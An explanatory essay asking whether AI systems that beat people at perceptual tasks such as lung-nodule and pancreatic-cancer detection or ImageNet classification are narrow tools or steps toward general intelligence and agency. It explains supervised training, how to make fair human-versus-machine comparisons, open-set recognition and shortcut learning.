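# Superhuman Perception, General Intelligence, and the Difference Between AI Tools and AI Agents

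## Background: recognition systems, general intelligence, tools and agents

A recognition system is a program that identifies what is in an image, a sound or some other signal. Such programs sort photographs, turn speech into text and mark suspicious spots on medical scans, and at some of these tasks they make fewer mistakes than trained people. One common view is that these programs are specialised instruments that give people little to fear. Another is that their success is a sign that machines with human-like intelligence are close. Both views depend on how perception relates to general intelligence, and the first also depends on the difference between a tool and an agent.

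### A detector of lung nodules

A lung nodule is a small spot of dense tissue, usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. Screening programmes look for nodules with low-dose CT, an X-ray technique that images the chest slice by slice. *Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot et al., 2025) describes a program that finds nodules in these scans and scores how likely each one is to be malignant. Most of the team work for Median Technologies, a French company that sells such software. For comparison, 20 radiologists read scans from 481 patients, with four readings per scan. At a rate of one false alarm for every two scans, the radiologists found 82.4% of the malignant nodules on average and the program found 98.5%. The radiologists missed 8.2% of the malignant nodules altogether, most of them small, and the program found all of these.

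If the same scan shows a broken rib, the program cannot report it, because its designers restricted it to solid and part-solid nodules between 4 and 30 millimetres across. Bodard and colleagues note that incidental findings, meaning abnormalities other than the one the scan was for, "still rely entirely on the reading of radiologists". According to the clearance document from the FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices, the report from the company's commercial product, eyonis LCS, gives a slice number, a malignancy score, two pictures, the diameters and the volume for each nodule, which leaves no field for a broken rib.

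Broken ribs and other bone problems do turn up on these scans. According to *Implementation of the NHS England Lung Cancer Screening Programme over 5 years*, 205 of the 114,430 people scanned in England's national screening programme had a fracture with no history of injury, and 725 had some kind of bone abnormality. In *Identification and management of incidental findings*, Colucci, Garshick and colleagues (2025) reviewed the reports on 444 scans of US veterans in Boston, excluding any that raised suspicion of lung cancer. Every report listed at least one incidental finding, and the median was seven. Fourteen reports mentioned old or healed fractures, and one mentioned new ones.

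Rib fractures aren't especially hard for software to find, either. *Detection, Classification, and Segmentation of Rib Fractures From CT Data* (Den Hengst, Borren and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from programs that other teams had trained to find them. The programs found 86.7% of the fractures and clinicians found 75.4%. On scans from outside sources, the figures were 86.6% and 78.0%, but the reviewers considered that comparison undecided because of statistical uncertainty. Still, the nodule detector's failure to report rib fractures probably comes from what its developers trained it on and has little to do with how well it can pick out detail.

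### How supervised training works

Most modern recognition systems use many-layered networks, which are usually trained by supervised learning. This method, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a review of such networks, starts with examples that people have already labelled. *Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules* (Hendrix, Hendrix and colleagues, 2023) describes an academic nodule detector built with 1,490 scans containing 4,770 marked nodules. Some came from a public collection, and trained medical students marked the rest.

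The network is a stack of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in pixel values and produces a score for each category on a list, and the category with the highest score is the answer. LeCun and colleagues show one network's scores for a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog: 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian, 1.0 for Arctic fox and 0.4 for white wolf. A nodule detector works the same way, but with a much shorter list and at many places in the scan.

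Before training, the scores are worthless. The developers therefore choose a formula that measures how wrong they are. A simple one is

E = ½ (y − t)²

where y is the network's score and t is the score it should have given. Say the network gives 0.3 to a patch of lung that contains a nodule, and the right score is 1. The error is then ½ × 0.7², or 0.245. The slope of the error at that point is y − t = −0.7, and the minus sign means that a higher score would bring the error down. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus, and finds the corresponding slope for every weight in the network: how much the error would change if that one weight went up a little. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

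new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error for that weight

The computer repeats this over many small batches of examples until the average error stops falling. The developers then test the network on examples it has never processed, because it might have scored well on the training examples only by memorising them.

The network learns to recognize nodules from labeled scans, without anyone writing a description of a nodule into the program. Its early layers learn to respond to edges, and later layers to combinations of edges that help separate one label from another. People steer training mainly through the labels, and here fractures have none. If anything, training makes the network less likely to flag a fracture, because marking one as a nodule counts as an error and the next adjustment lowers that score. A network can also miss findings that have few labeled examples. The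 detector that Hendrix and colleagues built tended to miss non-solid nodules, which made up about a tenth of its training examples. They attributed this partly to the small number of examples and partly to how faint such nodules are on a scan.

Labels also help explain how a program can outperform people who do the same job. If radiologists' opinions were the only labels, the program would learn to agree with radiologists. Bodard and colleagues relied heavily on diagnoses confirmed by biopsies and years of follow-up, which a radiologist looking at a single scan does not have. Their system still learns from labeled examples, but it is more elaborate than the textbook network. It combines the votes of many small networks and decision trees, and it has separate parts for locating a nodule and for judging it.

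### Narrow and general, tool and agent

A narrow system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. The nodule detector is among the narrowest useful programs. General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, including new ones, though researchers have proposed competing formal definitions.

A tool returns information or a proposal and leaves the action to a person. An agent chooses and carries out actions to bring about an outcome, and adjusts to what happens along the way. The phrase "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. An entry on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, gives his example of Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. The nodule detector is also a tool, because the radiologist views its report next to the scan and decides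 what to do about the patient.

These two distinctions are separate but easy to confuse. Narrow and general describe how many things a system can do, while tool and agent describe what happens once it has an answer. Karnofsky kept them separate when he agreed that a generally intelligent agent would be dangerous but argued that developers could build general intelligence as a tool instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that a tool that powerful would raise similar difficulties of specification and safety. Both were discussing systems far more capable than a nodule detector.

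### The argument in five claims

The argument below is a reconstruction of a common line of thought, not a quotation from any one author.

1. The system beats humans at a perceptual task.
2. It sees only what its makers told it to look for.
3. So it is not generally intelligent.
4. So it is a tool and not an agent.
5. So it poses little of the risk people fear.

A claim that a system beats humans needs a stated task, a group of people to compare with and fair conditions, and the result can change with any of them. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial nodule detectors on routine hospital scans from 102 patients, with thicker slices than screening normally uses. The two radiologists did better, finding 90.4% and 94.3% of the nodules, while the programs found 89.2% and 80.2%. The better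 program nearly matched the weaker radiologist, but the programs raised more false alarms, at 5.28 and 7.97 per scan against 1.61 and 3.56. Median's own product has less impressive figures in the FDA document than the research program has in its comparison with radiologists. It flagged 84.5% of patients with cancer and correctly cleared 80.25% of those without, though on a different set of patients and with a different way of counting.

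The claim that the system sees only what its makers told it to look for is about how they built it, so success at detecting nodules cannot establish it. Someone has to show that the list of possible outputs is fixed and that the system can report nothing else. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) revives the old phrase "wishful mnemonics" for words like "understand" that describe a program in human terms and tempt people to credit it with the human ability. "Sees" and "told" are words of this kind. If "sees" means "reports", the detector's output fields come close to settling the matter. If it means that a broken rib leaves no trace anywhere in the network's calculations, the claim is far stronger, since early layers respond to edges and ribs have edges. The claim also implies that a person would have noticed the rib. That needs its own evidence,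 since Hendrix and colleagues point out that radiologists may concentrate on the main clinical question and stop searching.

The conclusion that the system is "not generally intelligent" follows only if the definition of intelligence takes breadth into account and the fixed list covers everything the system can do. The second assumption is reasonable for a free-standing nodule detector, but less so for a recognition component inside a larger program, where other parts might do things that aren't on the list.

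The step from "not generally intelligent" to "a tool and not an agent" depends on the unstated premise that only a generally intelligent system can be an agent. If that premise is false, a narrow system could still act on its own. Someone could also reach the same conclusion by looking at how people use the system instead of how intelligent it is. The FDA document does something like this when it describes the product as an aid that cannot substitute for a medical expert's judgement. On that view, the detector is a tool because of how people use it, and it could stop being one if that use changed.

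The last claim depends on which risk people have in mind. Some fear loss of control, meaning harm from an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they cannot correct. A system's lack of agency is clearly relevant to that risk, but less obviously relevant to misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. The hazards in the FDA document are more ordinary. They are false positives, which can frighten a healthy patient, and false negatives, which can leave a cancer undetected. Anyone making the argument therefore has to show that tools carry little of the particular risk at issue. They then have to extend the conclusion from one detector to AI systems in general, because hardly anyone feared the nodule detector.

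### The opposite inference

Other people conclude from the same successes that general AI must be near. People hoped for general AI long before these successes. In 1958, as Mitchell recounts, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a crude ancestor of today's networks, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, set a goal of getting "better than human level at all of the primary human senses" within five to ten years, and he listed those senses as vision, hearing, language and general cognition.

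There is still a serious case for the inference. For decades, perception looked like the hard part. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. If machines can now do the hard part, perhaps the rest will follow. The training procedure is also far more general than the programs it produces. LeCun and colleagues stress that a general-purpose procedure learns the network's features from data, so engineers do not design them by hand. With fracture labels instead of nodule labels, the same procedure produces a rib fracture detector.

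This reasoning depends on the assumption that a continuous path leads from skill at one task to competence at most tasks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this assumption the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The comparison works only if extending narrow skills cannot lead to general intelligence, which is the point in dispute.

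The nodule detector gives some support to each side. Bodard and colleagues credit its accuracy partly to specialisation, and report that large general-purpose medical models still did far worse at lung screening in 2025. One of those models scored 0.824 on scans from the American trial that supplied most of the study's data, while the detector scored 0.98 on its test scans from that trial. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Success at detecting nodules therefore seems to be poor evidence of generality. But Bodard and colleagues attribute the gap to the computing power needed to process three-dimensional scans and to a shortage of well-labelled ones, and more computing power and data could reduce both problems.

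## What it means to beat humans at a perceptual task

Some nodule detectors beat radiologists and others lost to them, in studies with different programs, scans and readers. "The program beats humans" is therefore incomplete, and nobody can judge the argument's first claim without knowing which program beat which readers on which scans.

### The conditions of a fair comparison

A comparison between a program and people has to specify the task, because naming the main object in a photograph and deciding whether to call a patient back are different skills. It also has to specify the images, because programs usually do best on images like the ones they trained on, and the people may have had no practice with those. Finally, it has to specify whether the people are untrained volunteers or specialists, and whether the program is compared with the average member of the group or the best one.

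Time is hard to account for when comparing people with image classifiers, because a typical classifier does the same amount of computation for every image, while a person may answer in two seconds or study it for half an hour. Missing context can also put people at a disadvantage. Radiologists in a hospital normally know why the patient came in and can look at earlier scans, but some experiments withhold both.

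That leaves the question of which errors count. In medical testing there are two kinds, and each has its own measure:

sensitivity = people with the disease whom the test flags ÷ all people with the disease

specificity = people without the disease whom the test clears ÷ all people without the disease

Suppose 10,000 people attend a screening, and 100 of them have cancer. A reader with a sensitivity of 80% finds 80 of the cancers and misses 20. If the same reader has a specificity of 98%, they correctly clear 9,702 of the 9,900 healthy people and give the other 198 a false alarm. So the reader flags 278 people, and fewer than a third of them have cancer, even though both percentages sound high. Accuracy alone would be a poor substitute for these two measures, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99% of these people while missing every cancer.

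Now suppose a second reader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. This reader finds ten more cancers but wrongly flags 297 more healthy people. Which reader is better depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. Most programs give each scan a score, so their users can make the same trade-off by moving the threshold above which a scan counts as suspicious. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

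### ImageNet and the human error of 5.1%

The best-known claim that a machine had overtaken people at recognition comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in a yearly competition. Programs trained on about 1.2 million photographs and then had to label 100,000 others, choosing from a fixed list of 1,000 categories that included "restaurant", "hook", "velvet" and more than a hundred breeds of dog.

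Each photograph had only one official label, even when it showed several things on the list. A picture of a desk might also contain a laptop, a mouse and a coffee mug, and a program had no way to tell which of them was the official label. The organisers therefore used a top-5 rule, under which a program gave five answers for each photograph and was marked correct if any matched the label.

The organisers took the test themselves to find out how people would do. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe a web page that showed one photograph next to all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Their first annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the program that had won that year's competition, got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong. A second annotator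 practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. The 5.1% figure that became "human performance" therefore came from one person, whom Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, identifies as Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford.

The first annotator and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the annotator's errors to fine distinctions, such as those between similar breeds of dog, and another 24% to not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet rarely had trouble with the breeds, but about a fifth of its errors involved objects that were small or thin in the picture, such as a quill in someone's hand. The annotator made no such errors. Much of the human error rate therefore reflected how well someone had memorised an unusual list of categories.

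A few months later, a team at Microsoft reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). They combined six networks to get this figure, and called it the first published instance of surpassing humans on this challenge. The margin was 0.16 percentage points, or roughly two photographs in 1,500. With a sample of that size, the human figure is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, so the two results were effectively a tie. The team wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general", and noted that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that any person would recognise.

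Some later accounts left out the caveat. According to Karlsson, Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* still listed image classification as a benchmark on which AI passed the human baseline in 2015, and a news article in *Nature* reported this as AI beating humans.

### Testing people again

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues ran a much more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They dropped the top-5 rule, partly because it makes some distinctions trivial. The list has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can name all five and be sure of a point. Three of the researchers reviewed every answer that 72 programs had given for about 40,000 photographs and decided which were correct. Each photograph could have several right answers, and programs and people got one guess per photograph.

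Five members of the team took the test. They practised on 3,000 photographs, wrote a guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge about the hardest breeds. During the test they could look at 100 example pictures per category, and they had no time limit. They spent a median of 26 seconds on each photograph, and at most 40 minutes. Half of the 2,000 test photographs came from the original ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the paper's authors had collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

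| Percentage correct | Original photographs | Newer photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, lowest to highest | 91.9 to 97.3 | 91.1 to 96.7 |
| Best program | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Five people, inanimate objects only | 97.0 to 99.1 | 96.7 to 99.8 |
| Best program, inanimate objects only | 95.0 | 89.1 |

Someone could honestly have reported a win for either the best program of 2020 or the five people, depending on which photographs they chose. On the original photographs, the program beat two of the five. On the newer ones, it lost to all of them because its accuracy fell by about six percentage points while theirs hardly changed. The people had trouble with dogs and other animals, and when those photographs were excluded, all five did better than the program.

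The five people tested were authors on the paper and had far more practice than an ordinary person would get. Three of them had also reviewed the answers for the test photographs, then avoided the material for six months. The other two had never worked with those photographs, and they also beat the best program on both sets. Prior exposure therefore probably doesn't explain the result, although five enthusiasts are still a small sample.

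### Where ImageNet stands now

Programs have improved since 2020, but the labels have turned out to be much worse than the organisers thought. Russakovsky and colleagues found about five wrong labels, or 0.3%, while checking the errors in their sample of 1,500 photographs. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, asked people to rate possible labels for the 50,000 photographs that researchers use to test their programs, and found no acceptable label for 3,163 of them. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, labelled the same 50,000 again from scratch. By their count, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the photographs show objects from more than one category, and 3.8% show nothing from any category on the list.

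A program that correctly identifies a mislabelled photograph is marked wrong, so wrong labels matter most when programs make few mistakes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) collected the 1,892 photographs on which 66 ImageNet-trained programs were all marked wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were the failures a tester hopes to find, in which the photograph was correctly labelled and showed a single listed object that no program could name.

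The new labels also change how different kinds of program compare. The best program that Volkov and colleagues tested, a classifier called EVA-02, scored 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new ones. GPT-5.4, a general vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2026, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. On photographs that show a single kind of object and whose original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 scored 46% and EVA-02 scored 36%. One plausible reason is that a program trained on ImageNet learns the habits of ImageNet's labellers as well as what the objects look like.

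People's labels are also no longer an unquestioned standard. In a set of difficult photographs where GPT-4o, an older model, disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time on a second look. Volkov and colleagues got their best labels by combining people and models, but they scored only programs against those labels, so we can't tell from their figures whether today's programs would beat the five people from 2020. The difference between a very good program and a very good person on this test is now smaller than the share of photographs whose original label was wrong.

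### The MASAI trial

In medicine, researchers can check answers against firmer evidence than another person's opinion, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent in time. The largest experiment of this kind is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read in one of two ways.

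In the control group of Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, two radiologists read each examination, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists knew the score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images once without help and then again with the program's marks on suspicious areas. The program also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and the radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the flag was obviously a false alarm.

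The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than the ones screening finds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the result. The table combines it with the workload and detection figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

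| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, screening found 338 of 420 known cancers, a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 262 of 355, or 73.8%, without it. The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without, and radiologists did 44.2% less reading with AI support.

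The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would count as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so it passed. But the confidence interval includes 1, and a difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women could easily be chance. Some coverage overstated this result, including The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

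The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, in which case detecting them is overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds should help distinguish between these possibilities.

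The researchers compared two radiologists with a combination of AI and radiologists. At least one radiologist read the images in both groups, and the program could not recall or clear anyone by itself. It never analysed the control group's images, so the trial has no score for the program alone to compare with the radiologists' results. The improvement could have come from the marks, the risk scores, the instruction about the top 1%, or radiologists having more attention to spare. The trial is therefore only indirect evidence of how well the program reads images, though it is strong evidence about a way of organising screening. Jessie Gommers told The ASCO Post that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI".

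### AI alone against specialists

*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) describes PANORAMA, a study that tested a program by itself at detecting the most common form of pancreatic cancer, which doctors often find too late to treat. The researchers released scans from 2,224 patients as training material for an open competition. They then combined the three best entries into one system and tested it on withheld scans from 1,130 other patients.

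Sixty-eight radiologists from 12 countries, with a median of nine years' experience, read scans from 391 of those patients. Tissue samples or at least three years of follow-up established who had cancer. The system had an AUROC of 0.92, and the radiologists averaged 0.88. The researchers had decided beforehand to test whether the system was at least as good as the radiologists and then whether it was better, and it passed both tests.

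OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study* compares the AI system's errors with the radiologists'. At the threshold closest to routine practice, the radiologists missed 21 of the 144 cancers. The system missed 13 at the same specificity of 73.8%. When matched to the radiologists' sensitivity instead, it raised 48 false alarms, compared with their 65. So its advantage didn't come from trading one kind of error for the other.

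This is about as clean a win for AI as the field has produced, but the test conditions matter. The radiologists worked without the clinical history and earlier scans they would normally use. More than a third of the patients had cancer, a far higher share than in most clinics, and radiologists who expect that many cancers may judge scans differently. The researchers also compared the system with the average radiologist, so some of the 68 may have outperformed it. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review of the field, reports that neither PANORAMA nor another large study of pancreatic scans showed that using such a system improves survival.

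### What the word "superhuman" licenses

In PANORAMA, three programs working together distinguished patients with pancreatic cancer from patients without it, on one type of CT scan, better than the average of 68 radiologists who had only the scan to go on. It is fair to call that result "superhuman" if these conditions are stated. The result doesn't show that AI is better than radiologists, because a radiologist also has to report findings the programs weren't designed to detect. It is even weaker evidence of superhuman vision in general, since general models still score below ordinary people on some vision tests.

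The same restraint applies to sceptics. Karlsson tried three photographs on Google's image recognition service and concluded that AI does not beat humans at image recognition. The service got all three wrong, although a three-year-old had no trouble with them. Those failures refute the claim that AI can recognise anything in any photograph, but they have no bearing on whether a program can find a tumour in a pancreas. The first step of the argument can assume only a narrow claim of this second kind.

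## The claim that a recognition system sees only what it is told to look for

The argument's second claim is that a recognition system sees only what its makers told it to look for. The claim generalises from cases like the pancreas study, where the programs beat the average radiologist at finding one kind of tumour, but nobody designed them to report anything else.

"Told" could refer to the list of labels that the system can give as answers, the training objective (the measure of error that training reduces), or an instruction from a user, such as a typed question about a photograph. Instructions can make both people and AI models overlook things in plain view, but a nodule detector takes no instructions, so its blind spots must come from its labels and its training.

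### A closed list of labels

In closed-set recognition, every answer must come from a list fixed before training. A typical classifier produces one score for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = e^z(k) ÷ (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(n))

Here z(k) is the score for label k, n is the number of labels and e is about 2.718. Raising e to the power of each score makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one.

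Suppose a classifier has the labels "cat", "dog" and "horse", and gives a photograph scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. Dividing each by their sum, about 11.2, gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Suppose the photograph shows a teapot. The probabilities must still add up to one, so the classifier reports a cat with a probability of 0.66. That figure reflects how much better "cat" fits than "dog" or "horse", and "cat" may still fit very badly.

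Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which can be a useful warning sign. If all three scores were ten points lower, at −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9, the probabilities would be the same, because every term would shrink by the same factor. An image that barely resembles anything on the list can therefore get as confident an answer as one that strongly resembles a cat.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) gives examples from a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The network labelled a picture of rocks "baseball" and a fish outside those categories "hammerhead shark", with probabilities of only 0.15 and 0.25. Ignoring answers below some threshold could remove errors like these, but it would not reliably remove those caused by meaningless images that other researchers had constructed to score highly for a chosen label. One of these images got a probability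 of 0.98 for "hammerhead shark", while a real photograph of a hammerhead got 0.57, so any threshold low enough to accept the photograph would also accept the fake.

Many programs avoid softmax and give each finding its own yes/no output, with a separate probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

These probabilities don't have to add up to one, so the program can report several findings or none, and the teapot could get a low score for all three animals. But the program still can't report a finding that has no output. Imagine a chest program with outputs for nodules, emphysema and an enlarged heart. If a patient's only problem is a broken rib, the most accurate result it can give is "no" for all three, the same result it should give for a healthy patient.

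Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025) point out in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* that yes/no training can make matters worse, because it treats an unlabelled object as empty background and so lowers its score. Their detector, BOUND, has an additional score for whether a region contains any object at all. Regions compete for a fixed total of this score, so training doesn't explicitly force an unlabelled object's score to zero. When BOUND was trained with labels for only some of 80 kinds of everyday object, it found only 21% to 28% of the objects of the other kinds, though this was more than the earlier detectors in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues think it missed so many because detectors learn what counts as an object from the labelled kinds, and so tend to miss things that look very different.

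### Recognising that something is unknown

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave this problem a formal definition in 2013. In open-set recognition, a system meets classes that were absent from its training, and it must either assign an input to a known class or reject it as unknown. They measure how open a task is with a formula:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes))

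The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. If a system is trained on ten classes, has to identify those ten and encounters no others, its openness is 1 − √(20 ÷ 20), or zero. If it encounters 90 classes in use, its openness is 1 − √(20 ÷ 100), or about 55%. In most uncontrolled settings, the number of classes keeps growing and openness approaches 100%.

Training the system on an extra class called "other" is an incomplete solution, because nobody can collect examples of everything else. Scheirer and colleagues quote an adaptation of Tolstoy's line about unhappy families, in which "each negative example is negative in its own way".

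It helps to picture every image as a point in a space where similar images lie close together. As the survey *Managing the unknown* (2023) explains, a closed-set classifier divides the whole of this space among the classes it knows. A classifier that has learned to separate dogs from birds and frogs will therefore label a raccoon as a dog if it falls on the dogs' side of the boundary, however far it lies from any dog in the training data. Scheirer and colleagues call the danger of such mistakes open space risk, and one way they define it is as a fraction:

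open space risk = volume labelled "dog" that is far from any known dog ÷ total volume labelled "dog"

Their method trains a classifier to keep both this risk and the errors on the training examples low. It adds a second boundary on the far side of the dogs, so the label covers a slab of the space instead of extending indefinitely.

Bendale and Boult applied the idea to deep networks in a method called OpenMax. For each label, they average the full set of scores the network gives to training images it classifies correctly. A typical hammerhead image scores high for other sharks and for whales, and very low for baseballs. OpenMax then measures how far a new image's scores are from the average pattern for each of the image's leading labels. If the distance is unusually large compared with genuine examples, OpenMax moves some of that label's score to an extra answer, "unknown". The fake hammerhead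 scored high for hammerhead but had the wrong pattern across the other labels, and OpenMax cut its hammerhead probability from 0.98 to zero.

OpenMax has more trouble with an unknown that closely resembles something known, such as an unlisted species of shark. Later methods have similar limits. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes a network trained on handwritten digits and then tested on pictures of clothes. The network gave low uncertainty to some of the clothes and high uncertainty to some of the digits, so no cut-off could separate the two groups completely.

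Even perfect rejection would only partly solve the nodule detector's problem. The label "unknown" could prompt a radiologist to look again, but it would not identify a broken rib. The program would also have to examine the rib as a possible finding before it could label it "unknown".

### What the training objective rewards

The label list limits a system's answers, while the objective influences which evidence the system uses to choose among them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement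 but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to tell them apart by location instead of shape.

The developers wanted the network to use shape, but a rule based on shape and a rule based on position both give the right answer for every training picture. With a squared error, the slope shrinks to zero as the score approaches its target, so the weights stop changing, whichever clue produced the score. Geirhos and colleagues note that the error measure most often used for classification similarly encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple clue that works.

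Shortcuts also turned up in real applications. Networks that recognised cows on grass failed to recognise them on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, partly from a metal token that appeared in the images. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, it could guess fairly well without learning much about pneumonia.

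The pneumonia network is hard to reconcile with the claim that a system sees only what its makers told it to look for. It identified hospitals almost perfectly, though its makers never asked it to. Geirhos and colleagues also describe an Amazon hiring tool that learned from past decisions to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not solve the problem, because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Both systems picked up things their developers never intended them to look for. The claim is easier to defend if "told to look for" covers anything that reduces the training error, but it is then much less informative, because developers often don't know in advance what that will include.

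These examples are from 2020 or earlier, but newer models have related problems. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested programs that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. When only the instruction identified the task, one program completed the right task in 97% of trials. When the layout of the scene was enough to identify the task, it always ignored an instruction to do a different one. A program from another family followed the changed instruction in 28% of these trials. The researchers also added a visual tag that identified the task in every training image, but the program never learned to use it because the instructions already fitted the data.

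### The elephant in the living room

A network can also miss an object that is on its list. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) started with a photograph of a living room in which one of the best object detectors of the time had correctly found a person, a chair, some books and other items. They pasted an elephant from another photograph into the room at a series of positions. The detector missed the elephant at many of these positions and labeled it a chair at one. The elephant also changed the results for objects it didn't cover. The detector no longer found a cup and some books, and it labeled the real chair a couch.

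The label list cannot explain this, because "elephant" was on it and the training data contained elephants. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected that the main cause was interference between features from different parts of the image. They demonstrated this with a partly hidden cat that a detector had labelled a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the box around the cat didn't change the label. When they also blanked out the parts of the box that weren't cat, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

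The living-room example makes the problem look more common than it was. In a larger test, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 images and compared the detector's results for the original objects with its earlier ones. With a fairly loose standard for a match, about 21% of positions disturbed the results. When they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections, the figure was 4.5%. Much of the disruption therefore came from one object hiding part of another, a familiar difficulty. The pasted objects' unnaturally sharp edges may also have contributed.

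Rosenfeld said in Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* that a person would probably notice an elephant in a room. Tsotsos attributed part of the difference to people's ability to look again when a scene confuses them. The detectors in the experiment passed information through their layers in one direction and could not look again. These detectors are now eight years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. But the experiment still shows that putting something on the list doesn't guarantee that a system will find it.

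### What the inner layers contain

So far this section has mostly used "sees" to mean "reports", but the inner layers of a network often contain information that doesn't appear in its final output. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) examined a network trained to classify scenes. Some of its internal units responded to particular objects, although the training labels named only the scenes. Objects help distinguish scenes, so a network can benefit from detecting them even if it never reports them.

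This is why developers can reuse a network for a new task. They keep most of its layers, replace the last one and train the replacement on a modest number of new labels. The original training may not need labels. Zhang and colleagues built BOUND on image-processing layers that had learned from unlabelled pictures, and trained it to detect objects.

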